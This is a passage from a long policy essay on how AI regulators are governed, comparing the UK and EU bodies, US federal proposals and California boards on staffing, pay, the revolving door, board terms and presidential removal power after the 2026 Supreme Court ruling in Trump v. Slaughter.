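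Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes the institute as "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow. If Parliament gave the institute power to punish developers, developers might become less open with its testers. Parliament could then require access by law, but lawyers would probably be more involved in each test, and engineers might talk less freely with each other.

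British ministers have shaped the institute without publicly removing anyone. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced at a conference in Munich that he was renaming the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Ten days later, in *Letter AI Security Institute*, Kyle (2025) told the chair of the House of Commons science committee that the new name reflected a focus on risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime.

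The AI Security Institute's place in government is also changing. It still describes itself as a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, but Computer Weekly reported that Andy Burnham's incoming government planned to drop that department. By September 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, held posts in both the Cabinet Office and a department combining business, science and trade, according to the address on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). If the institute moves to the combined department, it may face the same tension between growth and safety that worries some American lawmakers.

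Its leaders are close to the Prime Minister too. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, also served as his office's AI adviser, and in September became the institute's vice-chair and security adviser to a government AI taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). In late November the directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote directly to Burnham in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), which the Prime Minister's Office published the day after its date.

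Like CAISSI, the British institute has moved closer to the head of government, but it has continued to publish, including a comparison that put leading open-weight models four to seven months behind closed ones in cyber capability. A testing body can therefore be close to political leaders and still publish its findings, though British ministers could presumably prevent this if they wanted to.

With a named person in charge, MPs know whom to blame, but they have not always found the institute easy to question. The House of Commons Business and Trade Committee publicly complained to de Zoete that the institute had taken almost two months to answer a meeting request. The institute then offered a date when members would be away. These delays held up the committee's inquiry.

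### The European office and New York's

Unlike the other two, the EU AI Office can enforce rules on AI developers. The European Commission, the EU's executive, set it up in January 2024 inside its department for digital policy. The EU's AI Act gives the Commission sole power to enforce the act's rules on general-purpose models, and the Commission entrusts this work to the office. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, require access to a model for testing, and order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. It can fine a developer up to 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

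These powers make the office less dependent on the companies' goodwill, because a developer that refuses access risks a fine. Testers still need to know what to ask for, because a company's engineers will understand their model better than any official and can answer a badly worded question truthfully without revealing much.

The Commission planned for about 140 staff when it organized the office in 2024, and it reported more than 125 in 2025. Only some of them oversee frontier models, because the office also promotes European AI research and adoption. Only one of its original five units dealt specifically with AI safety.

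It hired many of its first technical specialists as contract agents, who are temporary EU employees. EU staff rules generally limit such contracts to six years in one institution, so a specialist who joined in 2024 might have to leave in 2030, when she has come to know the companies and their models well. Permanent officials have more job security, but they usually have to pass the EU's general entrance competitions, which are slow and suit lawyers and economists better than machine-learning engineers.

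The office's staff build the case against a developer, but the decision to fine it legally belongs to the Commission, whose 27 members are mostly former national politicians. The commissioners can delegate some decisions, and a company can challenge a fine at the EU's Court of Justice. An advisory forum and a scientific panel give opinions but have no vote.

The Commission also negotiates trade with the United States, where most frontier developers are based, so its leaders might delay a fine because of a tariff dispute, even if the office had strong evidence. The director would find it hard to resist, because EU rules let the Commission retire senior managers early in the interests of the service.

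New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, creates an office inside an existing regulator, the Department of Financial Services, whose head the governor appoints with the state senate's consent. The office will assess large developers and publish annual reports, while the Attorney General can go to court for penalties. The department already supervises banks and insurers and charges them for the cost, so it has experience examining powerful companies without relying on yearly funding from politicians. But its bank examiners have no obvious advantage in judging whether a model could help someone build a weapon. The law takes effect in January 2027, so the office has no record to judge yet.

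### Career managers and political appointees

AI bodies are too new to show whether career officials manage better than political appointees, but there is some evidence from other parts of the US government. *Testing Pendleton's Premise* (2007), by the political scientist David Lewis, compared the two using scores that the George W. Bush administration had given to about 600 federal programs. Reviewers rated each program from 0 to 100, with half the score for results and the rest for purpose, planning and management.

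Programs under career managers scored around five points higher after Lewis accounted for other differences between the programs. Looking for the reason, he found that career managers had spent longer in their agencies and stayed longer in their posts, and that both were associated with better scores. Appointees had more education on average and more management experience outside government, but neither was associated with better scores.

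Nick Gallo and Lewis later compared appointees by background in *The Consequences of Presidential Patronage for Federal Agency Performance* (2012). They found that programs run by people who had come from a campaign or party job performed worse than those run by other appointees.

These results may be skewed because presidents don't assign managers at random and may send appointees to programs that are already in trouble or under political attack. The White House budget office also produced the scores, so they may partly reflect that administration's preferences. Most importantly, the scores measured how well people ran a program, and a well-run regulator can still set a threshold that the public would reject.

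If Lewis is right that time in the agency makes managers better, a center that loses one director after four days and the next after three months gives up much of the benefit of being a civil-service division. Outside management experience didn't help in his data, which is a reason for some caution about hiring a star from industry to run a regulator. The finding applies less well to technical knowledge. In 2007 a federal program could usually find experts who had spent decades in government, but almost nobody has spent ten years in government testing frontier models.

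### Pay and recruitment

The main US federal pay scale was capped at $195,200 in 2025, while leading AI companies have advertised base salaries above $300,000 for research engineers, plus shares. Kratsios told Congress that the center struggles to hire testers because they could easily earn more in the private sector.

The UK has dealt with this by paying more. In 2025 the institute advertised technical jobs at about £65,000 to £145,000, combining a normal civil-service salary with an allowance for technical skill. Leading laboratories still offer much more, but some people will take a pay cut for work they think is important, especially if they get capable colleagues and early access to models, and the allowance makes the cut easier to accept.

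American officials have put more emphasis on short stints in government. Kratsios wants talented people to come for "tours of duty". NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* invited experts to apply through federal hiring or come as guest researchers, who can contribute without becoming permanent officials.

High staff turnover undermines the main argument for a civil-service division. In a team of 60, about 30 people leave every year if the average stay is two years, compared with about 10 if it is six. With two-year stays, the team would spend much of its time recruiting and training, and a company under investigation could expect the investigators to leave before they finished.

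The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes that the Commerce Department sponsor a federally funded research center, which an outside contractor would run. Because its staff would not be civil servants, the contractor could hire them faster and pay them more than the government pay scale allows. The government already uses this model for several national laboratories, including ones that work on nuclear weapons.

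Under that arrangement, the laboratory would do the testing and officials would make the decisions. Officials would still need enough expertise to notice when the laboratory was wrong, so the government could not contract out all its technical jobs.

### The revolving door

The people best able to test a frontier model have often worked for a company that makes one. Christiano and Leung used to work at OpenAI, and Burns at Anthropic. People also leave government for AI companies. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, joined Anthropic in 2025, within months of leaving government. The public evidence on AI institutes consists mostly of individual cases like these, which can't show what share of testers leave for companies they have tested, or how soon.

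Critics call this movement the revolving door and fear that officials will go easy on companies that might hire them later. But officials might also be tougher to impress a future employer, and research on other regulators has found evidence of both effects.

Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann studied US patent examiners in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018). Examiners approved more applications from firms that later hired them, and were also more generous to other firms that might have hired them. The extra patents appeared to be lower quality, since later inventors cited them less.

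*The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (2015), by Ed deHaan and colleagues, followed 336 lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial markets regulator, across 284 civil cases about misleading accounts. Its results, by contrast, mostly fit the idea that lawyers who expected to move to private firms enforced the law more aggressively to demonstrate their skill.

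The evidence on banking regulators is similar. *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (2014), by David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi, traced careers through résumés posted online. More regulators left for private jobs when the economy was booming, and also when enforcement was intense. If banks were rewarding leniency, one would expect fewer to leave when enforcement was intense. Lucca, Seru and Trebbi thought it more likely that strict and complicated rules made people who understood them more valuable.

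The difference may depend on what the official does. An examiner who approves a doubtful patent does the applicant a direct favor, while a trial lawyer builds a reputation by winning. AI testers look more like the lawyers, because finding a dangerous flaw that everyone else missed shows their skill to potential employers. An official who decides whether to seek a penalty or delay a release is closer to the patent examiner. A regulator might therefore apply stricter rules to officials who make those decisions than to testers.

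AI also has far fewer employers than banking. A bank examiner who offends one bank can apply to thousands of others, but an AI tester may deal with all of the handful of companies that train frontier models. An official could go easy on the whole industry without having a particular job in mind. Researchers would struggle to detect this, because a frontier regulator makes a few large decisions a year, while a patent office makes hundreds of thousands.

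US ethics law permanently bars former officials from representing a company before the government on a specific matter they handled, and it bars senior officials from lobbying their old department for a year after they leave. Neither rule prevents a tester from immediately taking a research job at the company whose model she has just tested.

Congress could ban such moves for a year or two, but people from the laboratories might then refuse to join the government, since the ban would shut them out of their own field when they left. Congress could make the ban fairer by continuing to pay them while it lasted. If ten people left each year on salaries of $195,200, a one-year ban would cost about $2 million, or a fifth of CAISSI's current annual budget.

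## Appointed boards and single heads: appointment, terms and removal

A board spreads each decision over several people, and in theory five or nine members are harder for a politician to replace than one director. In practice, that depends on who appoints the members, how long they serve and whether anyone can dismiss them early. In June 2026 the US Supreme Court took away the strongest protection Congress had given federal boards, so a federal AI board would now be much less independent than the same board in California's state government could be.

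### How a new government takes over a board

Suppose a board has five members with staggered five-year terms, one of which ends each year. A new government can appoint a majority in just over two years if it takes office the day before a term ends, but needs three years if it takes office the day after. Staggered terms therefore protect the previous government's majority for at least half of a four-year mandate, unless members resign or already agree with the new government.

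The calculation holds only if nobody can dismiss the members early. Members of SB 1047's board served at pleasure, so a new governor could have dismissed five of the nine on taking office. The Senate would have had to confirm the replacements, but California law generally lets appointees serve for up to a year before that vote, and the new members could have approved or rejected rules during that time.

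The governor could also have dismissed the five and left their seats empty. A board can act only when a quorum of its members is present, and the usual legal rule sets the quorum at a majority of all seats, including vacant ones. The four remaining members would have been one short of a quorum, so the board could not have approved any new rules.

Dividing appointments among several officials, such as a governor, an attorney general and two legislative leaders, also prevents a single election from changing the whole board. It offers little protection when all the officials belong to one party.

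Many federal boards also have a party-balance rule. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition and consumer protection law, has five members with staggered seven-year terms, and no more than three can belong to the same party. Because of this rule, a new president usually has some allies on the board already, which shortens the wait for a majority. When President Trump returned to office in January 2025, the FTC had three Democrats and two Republicans. Its Democratic chair, Lina Khan, resigned within weeks, which left Trump one appointment away from a majority.

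The president had already chosen a new chair on his first day, because the law lets him pick one from the sitting members without a Senate vote. A chair usually directs the staff and decides when a proposal comes to a vote. A new government can therefore stop work it dislikes before it has enough votes on the board to reverse that work.

Rules on appointment and terms depend on for-cause protection, which allows members to be removed only for specified reasons. California's Public Utilities Commission, which regulates private power companies, has a strong form of this protection. The governor appoints its five members to staggered six-year terms with the Senate's approval, but cannot dismiss them. Only the Legislature can, by a two-thirds vote of each house, for incompetence, neglect of duty or corruption.

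### The California Privacy Protection Agency

California has a working board with rules very similar to those for SB 1047's board, which never met. It governs the California Privacy Protection Agency, which voters created in November 2020 by approving Proposition 24. The agency writes and enforces rules on how businesses use personal data. The governor appoints two of the board's five members, including the chair. The Attorney General, the Senate Rules Committee and the Speaker of the Assembly appoint one each. Members should have expertise in privacy, technology and consumer rights, and the law reserves no seat for industry or any other group. They work part-time, for a daily fee that Proposition 24 set at $100, and hire an executive director to run the staff.

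SB 1047 almost certainly borrowed its membership rules from the law governing this agency. The two laws have nearly the same rules on outside influence, incompatible work, service at the pleasure of the appointing authority, and the eight-year limit.

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation of 2016, which predates both laws, has nearly the same wording on influence for the people who run national privacy regulators. It also lets a government dismiss them only for serious misconduct or because they no longer meet the conditions for the job. California copied the instruction to be independent but not the limit on dismissal that helps people follow it.

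SB 1047 also left out Proposition 24's limits on jobs after board service. A former privacy board member must wait a year before joining a company that the agency or the state recently took action against, and two years before accepting pay to represent anyone in a matter before the agency.

In November 2024 the privacy board voted 4 to 1 to start formal rulemaking on automated decision systems, such as software that screens applicants for jobs or loans. The draft would have required businesses to assess the risks of these systems, tell people about them and often let people opt out. Alastair Mactaggart, the property developer who had paid for much of the Proposition 24 campaign, cast the dissenting vote. He thought the rules went too far.

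Business groups and some legislators argued that the agency was claiming powers over AI that belonged to the Legislature. In April 2025 Governor Newsom wrote to the agency to warn about the cost. About a week later, the board voted unanimously to narrow the draft. It removed the references to artificial intelligence, dropped the provisions on behavioral advertising, and limited the rules to systems that replace or nearly replace human decisions. CalMatters, a California news organization, reported that agency staff expected first-year compliance costs to fall from $834 million to $143 million, and that 90 percent of the businesses originally covered would no longer have to comply. The board adopted the final rules in July 2025, and businesses must comply with the rules on automated decisions from January 2027.

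Newsom dismissed no one. He had appointed only two of the five members, yet all five voted for the narrower draft, so fear of losing their seats can't be the whole explanation. The members also faced possible lawsuits and new legislation to limit the agency, and some may have found the objections convincing. Vinhcent Le, who had led much of the work on the draft, had left the board by then, but he had held the Speaker's seat, not one of the governor's.

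Still, the case suggests that a board may not resist pressure on AI rules. Splitting the appointments among four authorities did not help much when the governor, leading legislators and large companies all wanted the same thing.

### What the Supreme Court decided about removal

For most of the last century, Congress could protect members of federal boards from being fired without cause. President Franklin Roosevelt fired an FTC commissioner, William Humphrey, over policy differences, and in 1935 the Supreme Court ruled in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* that Roosevelt had no right to do so. The Court reasoned that the FTC's work was more like a legislature's or a court's than the executive branch's, so the commissioners did not have to answer to the president.

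The Court later refused to extend this reasoning to agencies with a single head. In *Seila Law v. Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2020), it struck down for-cause protection for the bureau's director, and in *Collins v. Yellen* (2021) it did the same for the head of a housing finance agency. Neither case overturned *Humphrey's Executor*, as Ballotpedia notes. For the next few years, anyone designing a federal AI regulator had a good legal reason to prefer a board, because its members could still have for-cause protection.

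That reason has now largely disappeared. In March 2025 Trump fired the FTC's two remaining Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. The law allowed dismissal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, but Trump claimed none of these and told them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued and won in the lower courts, but the Supreme Court ruled against her 6 to 3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* on June 29, 2026, and overruled whatever was left of *Humphrey's Executor*.

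Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, so the president must be able to dismiss anyone who uses it on his behalf. He pointed to three of the FTC's powers as plainly executive: writing rules with the force of law, judging cases against companies in-house, and suing for penalties in federal court.

A strong AI regulator would use executive power, whether by changing a compute threshold by regulation, revoking an auditor's license or suing a developer that hid an incident. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), Congress probably can no longer protect the members of any commission with such power from removal without cause.

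Roberts's main argument was that if the president cannot dismiss a board's members, voters have nobody to punish for its bad decisions. He added that agencies supposedly free of the president often become more obedient to Congress. Justice Sonia Sotomayor replied in dissent that Congress had created independent commissions since 1887 and that the Constitution's text does not mention dismissal. Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with Roberts but saw a danger in the result, because the president now controls enormous powers that Congress had given these agencies on the understanding that they would be independent.

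Roberts's argument applies well to choosing a threshold, which is partly a political judgement. It applies less well when the regulator must decide whether to block one company's model. A president who dislikes the company, or has friends at its competitor, could dismiss members until he got the decision he wanted, and few voters would know enough about the model to object.

### What is left of federal protection

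The governors of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, have so far kept their protection from removal. On the same day as *Slaughter*, the Court ruled in *Trump v. Cook* on the attempted dismissal of Lisa Cook, one of the governors. Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, reports that the justices voted 5 to 4 to leave in place an order that keeps Cook in office while her lawsuit continues. That is narrower than upholding the governors' protection, which is how the Congressional Research Service describes the ruling. Roberts relied on a tradition of independent central banking dating back to the country's first national banks, and a new AI agency has no comparable history.

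A body without executive power may also be able to keep for-cause protection. The Supreme Court cited an earlier case that distinguished suing people from powers "of an investigative and informative nature", which can merely assist Congress. Congress might therefore be able to create a protected board that investigated AI incidents and published its findings, as long as someone else wrote the rules and imposed the penalties, though no court has confirmed this.

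The Congressional Research Service warns that the ruling also raises questions about the position of lower-ranking officers appointed by a department head, and possibly about the job protection of ordinary civil servants. If courts extended the ruling to civil servants, it would weaken the main advantage of a civil-service division, because its testers could be fired over an unwelcome finding.

Congress can still require Senate confirmation for board members and a quorum or supermajority for decisions. If a five-member board could have at most three members from one party and needed four votes for any decision, a president could fire both opposition members, but the three remaining allies could not decide anything. To get a decision, the president would have to nominate someone from outside the party whom the Senate would confirm, and that person would have to vote with the other three.

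This rule lets the opposition block decisions but not make them. It works well if the main fear is that a president will use the regulator against a company, but it is a hazard if the main fear is that nobody will stop a dangerous model, because a president who wants no action only has to leave seats empty.

Congress could also write for-cause protection into a new AI law and hope that the Court treats it as an exception. That would be risky because when the Court strikes down such a clause, it usually leaves the rest of the law in place, so the agency would keep all its powers and the president would control them. A cautious drafter could add a provision that ends those powers if the Court strikes down the protection.

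### Why state boards are different

*Slaughter* interprets the part of the federal Constitution that creates the presidency. It does not govern how states organize their own governments. Most states never put all executive power in one person. Californians, for example, elect their Attorney General separately from the governor, and the two can be rivals.

California could therefore give an AI board the same for-cause protection as its Public Utilities Commission. Its Legislature can also choose some of the members, as it would have done for the board proposed in SB 1047. Congress can't choose members of a federal regulator, because the Supreme Court ruled in *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976) that Congress may not appoint officials who enforce the law.

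Under California's constitution, a board can be open to legal challenge partly because its members lack protection against dismissal, whereas at the federal level, under *Slaughter*, the legal risk comes from giving them that protection. Legislative leaders used to appoint two-thirds of the voting members of the California Coastal Commission, which controls building along the coast, and could dismiss them at will. A state appeals court held that this gave the Legislature too much control over an executive body. The Legislature then gave its appointees fixed terms, and the California Supreme Court upheld the new arrangement in *Marine Forests Society v. California Coastal Commission* (2005).

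SB 1047 would probably have passed this test, since legislative leaders would have appointed only four of the nine members. But the drafters chose to have members serve at pleasure, when they could have given them fixed terms with for-cause protection.

A protected state board is useful only if federal law leaves it something to decide. The July version of the FRONTIER Act, the leading House bill on frontier AI, would have barred states from imposing new obligations on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). In November, Representative Lori Trahan, who co-wrote the bill, published an outline that would let stronger state laws stand.

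### Partisan votes and empty seats

Lawyers and political scientists have long disagreed about whether party-balance rules work, since a president could satisfy them by appointing sympathetic members of the other party. *Partisan Balance with Bite* (2018), by Brian Feinstein and Daniel Hemel, tested this by estimating the political views of 578 appointees to 23 federal agencies, largely from their campaign donations. Appointees from the opposing party mostly held views typical of that party, so presidents were generally not filling these seats with allies. The rules' effect had grown stronger as the two parties moved apart.

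The same polarization makes the majority more loyal to the president. Neal Devins and David Lewis argued in *Not-So Independent Agencies* (2008) that presidents increasingly appoint committed partisans to their own party's seats, while the opposition's Senate leaders strongly influence who fills the rest. A commission may resist a new president until its majority changes, but after that it will usually go along with the White House.

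Together, these findings suggest that a party-balanced AI board would have a minority of real critics who would usually be outvoted. They would still be useful, because a member who loses a vote has seen the evidence and can publish a dissent that helps reporters, judges and legislators know what to examine.

After *Slaughter*, a president can remove commissioners who disagree with the administration. On July 1, 2026, two days after the ruling, the FTC voted 2 to 0 to seek comment on a policy statement about state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Under the proposed statement, federal law would override a law like Colorado's AI Act where the two conflict. The commission used to have opposition members who could have dissented and explained why.

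Empty seats have done more obvious damage. The Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears appeals from federal employees who have lost their jobs, lacked a quorum from January 2017 to March 2022 and accumulated a backlog of about 3,800 cases. The Federal Election Commission lost its quorum in 2019, in 2020 and again in 2025.

The National Labor Relations Board had only two of its five members from the start of 2008 until March 2010, and those two decided almost 600 cases. The Supreme Court ruled in *New Process Steel v. NLRB* (2010) that two members could not exercise the board's powers, which put all those decisions in doubt. The board lost its quorum again in January 2025, when Trump dismissed Gwynne Wilcox, and did not regain it until December.

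The harm from an empty AI board would depend on what happens by law when the board cannot act. Under SB 1047, developers would have continued under the old threshold. If a law required the regulator's approval before every release, a board without a quorum would block all new frontier models, and the industry would press Congress to fill the seats quickly or change the law. Lawmakers can choose this default, and it may matter more than the number of seats.

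### A single head and the aviation model

A single head can act faster than a board. If an auditor reports on a Friday night that a model is helping attackers break into power stations, one official can sign an order in an hour. A board would have to find three members with security clearances and brief them. With a single head, the public also knows whom to blame, although frequent changes at the top weaken that advantage, as they have at CAISSI.

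The drawback of a single head is that one dismissal can change the direction of the whole agency. In February 2025 Russell Vought became acting director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and told its staff to stop nearly all their work. The bureau gets its money from the Federal Reserve rather than through Congress's yearly budget, but that did not stop its head from cutting back its work.

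Since *Slaughter*, the president can dismiss a federal board as easily as a single director. A board still has several people who see the evidence, and replacing all of them takes several Senate votes. These advantages are smaller than the ones boards had before the ruling, and a board acts more slowly than a single director, which matters for a regulator that may need to issue emergency orders.

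Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in June 2026 that an AI regulator copy the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The FAA is part of the Department of Transportation and has no governing board. The president appoints a single administrator to run it, with the Senate's consent. The agency must certify a new type of airliner before the plane can carry passengers, and it can ground aircraft without first asking a judge.

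The FAA administrator has a five-year term, which is meant to keep the job out of the election cycle, but the law does not prevent earlier dismissal, and recent administrators have not stayed that long. Stephen Dickson left in 2022 after less than three years. Acting heads then ran the agency for about a year and a half until Michael Whitaker took over. He left after about fifteen months, when Trump returned to office.

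The FAA let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX because Boeing had more engineers who understood the aircraft. Two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, and the FAA grounded the model only after many other countries had. This failure, the FAA's best known, had little to do with who ran the agency. An AI regulator that relied on developers to test their own models could make the same mistake whether a director or a board ran it.

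Aviation safety also depends on the National Transportation Safety Board, which people who recommend copying the FAA can easily overlook. The board investigates crashes and recommends changes, but it can't make rules or punish anyone. Its five members serve five-year terms. No more than three can belong to the same party, and the law requires at least three to have relevant technical expertise. An AI version could investigate incidents and criticize the regulator as well as the developers.

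A board like this has mostly investigative powers, which might help it keep its removal protection after *Slaughter*. But the safety board's members have for-cause protection by statute, and Trump still dismissed its vice chair, Alvin Brown, in May 2025. Congress might have a better chance of protecting an AI investigation board's members if it put the board in the legislative branch, outside the president's control.

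### The federal proposals of 2026

Congress has moved toward the single-head model with little public debate about boards. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte released in June, would have written the Commerce Department's AI testing center into law under its earlier name, CAISI. The Commerce Secretary would have chosen the director, and the center's guidelines would have been voluntary, according to the *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section* from Trahan's office. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) traces the provisions on the center to an earlier bipartisan bill, the Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act.

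Under a long-standing legal principle, whoever appoints an official can also dismiss them unless a law provides otherwise. The Secretary could therefore have removed the director at any time, as the Secretary already could.

The drafters then split their draft into separate bills to avoid sending one bill to as many as eight committees. Eleven of them cleared the House Science Committee in the summer but had not reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The safety rules went into the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on July 23.

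The FRONTIER Act divides the work between two political appointees, the Secretary of Commerce and an Under Secretary. The Under Secretary licenses the independent organizations that audit developers. An auditor that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours (Office of Rep. Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026), and the Secretary then considers an emergency order. The president appoints both officials with the Senate's consent and can dismiss either.

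The LessWrong essay *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* criticizes the July version for giving little attention to the office that would carry it out. The essay also points out that the Under Secretary could raise the threshold of 10^26 operations but not lower it. If testers found that smaller models had become dangerous, Congress would have to pass another law. This limits how far an overzealous official could extend the rules, but it wouldn't stop an official who wanted to exempt more developers.

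Two stronger proposals appeared in early December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them with Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act and finds that all three would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. It describes no governing board or reserved seat in any of the three.

The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them, even internally. The Commerce Secretary could block a release, and CAISI could limit how fast a developer's models gained new capabilities. That last power would let the center ban fully automated AI research. (Senator Mark Warner has used the same name for a different proposal, which would have NIST lead the testing.)

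The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on December 3, would require companies to get a license before releasing an advanced model. It relies on independent auditors for testing, as the FRONTIER Act does.

| Proposal | Who would lead | Who could dismiss them | What the government could block | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act draft | CAISI's director, chosen by the Commerce Secretary | The Secretary | Nothing through CAISI's guidelines, which are voluntary | Split into separate bills; none known to have passed the House |
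| FRONTIER Act | An Under Secretary of Commerce; the Secretary for emergency orders | The president | A model's development, release or internal use, in an emergency | July version in committee; Trahan has revised it |
| SAFE AI Act draft | The Commerce Secretary, with CAISI | The president, for the Secretary | The release of an unacceptably dangerous model; growth in capabilities beyond set limits | Discussion draft |
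| MONITOR Act | A new regulator in the Commerce Department | The president, directly or through the Secretary | Any covered release without a license | Introduced in the Senate on December 3 |

Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January will have to be reintroduced. Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), but they will not have the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto by Trump. Obernolte had not agreed to Trahan's changes to the FRONTIER Act. Of the three newest proposals, only the SAFE AI Act had sponsors from both parties.

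These bills would give their strongest powers to officials whom Trump can dismiss. Some supporters of the bills want tougher rules on AI companies but also accuse his administration of favoring or punishing particular ones. The federal government banned Anthropic from the Pentagon in February and made it suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Whatever the merits of those decisions, they show why a developer might fear an emergency power under political control.

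Anthropic's draft bill would address this by relying on a judge instead of a board. The Commerce Department would have to convince a federal court in Washington, DC, that a model posed a foreseeable and imminent danger. The likely toll would have to exceed either 50 deaths and serious injuries or $1 billion in losses. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. Federal judges serve for life, so they have far more protection from removal than any board member could now get.

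Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called Anthropic's leaked draft bill weaker than the FRONTIER Act but saw a possible reason for the weakness. In comments quoted in thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, he said that emergency shutdowns and rulemaking were the easiest powers for a hostile president to abuse against one company. Thezvi, however, thought Anthropic was protecting itself from enforcement at the expense of safety.

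A judge is a good check on a decision about one model, because there are facts to dispute and the company has lawyers to dispute them. But a court can act only when the department brings a case. If the Secretary decides to leave a dangerous model alone, that decision will never reach Anthropic's judge, whereas a board member who disagreed could at least say so in public.

Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed has proposed an independent AI safety agency, according to Crowell & Moring. After *Slaughter*, Congress could make such an agency separate from the Commerce Department but probably not independent of the president.

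### Oversight from the White House

For now, federal oversight runs mostly through the White House. MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight* reports that Trump signed the voluntary accord of September 29, 2026, with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, and called it "morally binding". Schiff objected that the profit motive was too strong for that to be enough, and that more careful companies would fall behind their competitors.

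The Super Intelligence Force, the White House body under Jay Clayton, set the end-of-December deadline for hiring auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues. Congress did not create the Force, so no statute sets its powers, membership or terms of office. The president chose its head and can replace him without giving a reason.

This arrangement has some of the advantages of a single head in an extreme form. The White House obtained promises from six competitors in one day, while Congress has spent years on bills that have not passed. The companies have reason to take the deadline seriously because the government showed in June that it could take a model off the market. Hashim and colleagues describe the MONITOR Act's licensing system as in effect formalizing the administration's current approach.

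If that is right, developers already need something close to permission, but they have no published standards, no deadline for an answer and no obvious way to appeal. A company on good terms with the president may prefer this to a statute, but its competitors have less reason to. The next president could also end the Force and abandon the accord on the first day in office.

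## Seats reserved for the AI industry

The federal bills of late 2026 would keep AI companies outside the regulator, where they could lobby, negotiate with or sue it. SB 1047 would have given the industry a vote on the regulator's rules. The June 2026 version of SB 813 reserved seats for businesses in general.

### The argument for a seat

Companies that train frontier models know things that officials can't look up, such as how a model behaved before the company added safeguards, or how long a thorough test takes. Financial regulators have a similar problem. *Making Good Financial Regulation* (2021) accepts that rule-makers need the industry's help to write sensible policy, and that some industry influence is therefore inevitable.

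Suppose the staff draft a rule requiring developers to repeat all their safety tests whenever they change a released model. A company that updates its model every week would have to test constantly or leave small faults in place. A board member who had managed releases would probably notice this, and might suggest repeating the tests only after changes that make the model more capable. Reiss (2012) argues more generally that industry can help regulators avoid unintended harm, but treats the question of when a close relationship between the two serves the public as an empirical one.

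An industry board member is also easier for the public to monitor than a lobbying campaign. California's open-meeting law generally requires state boards to announce their meetings and vote in public, so reporters could see how the industry member voted. They would learn much less about a phone call between a company's lobbyist and the governor's office. But a company with a seat on the board could still lobby privately.

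The information argument has a similar weakness. The bill that the California Legislature passed also required the Government Operations Agency to consider industry's views when it revised the thresholds or wrote audit rules. Companies could have told the staff about the weekly updates while the rule was still a draft, so the seat would have added only a vote on the final rule.

Businesses already appear to influence regulation without a vote. *A Bias Towards Business?* (Yackee and Yackee, 2006) examined almost 1,700 public comments on US federal rules and found that agencies appeared to change their final rules to suit business commenters but not other commenters.

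A regulator can also get information through the power to punish companies that withhold it. *The Benign Big Gun*, a chapter in Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite's book *Responsive Regulation* (1992), draws on a study of 96 Australian regulatory agencies. One group had enormous powers, such as closing a business or keeping a product off the market, but hardly ever used them. Ayres and Braithwaite suggest that companies cooperate more readily when they know a regulator can punish them severely, though the data could not show whether these agencies achieved more than others. If this is right, the EU AI Office may learn more from its power to demand documents than SB 1047's board would have learned from its industry member.

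### Capture and how to prove it

The economist George Stigler made the classic argument against trusting industry with this kind of influence in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that industries generally obtain regulation for themselves and that it then operates mainly for their benefit. Most later work on regulatory capture starts from this article, although *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, by Carrigan and Coglianese, points out that he never used the phrase in it.

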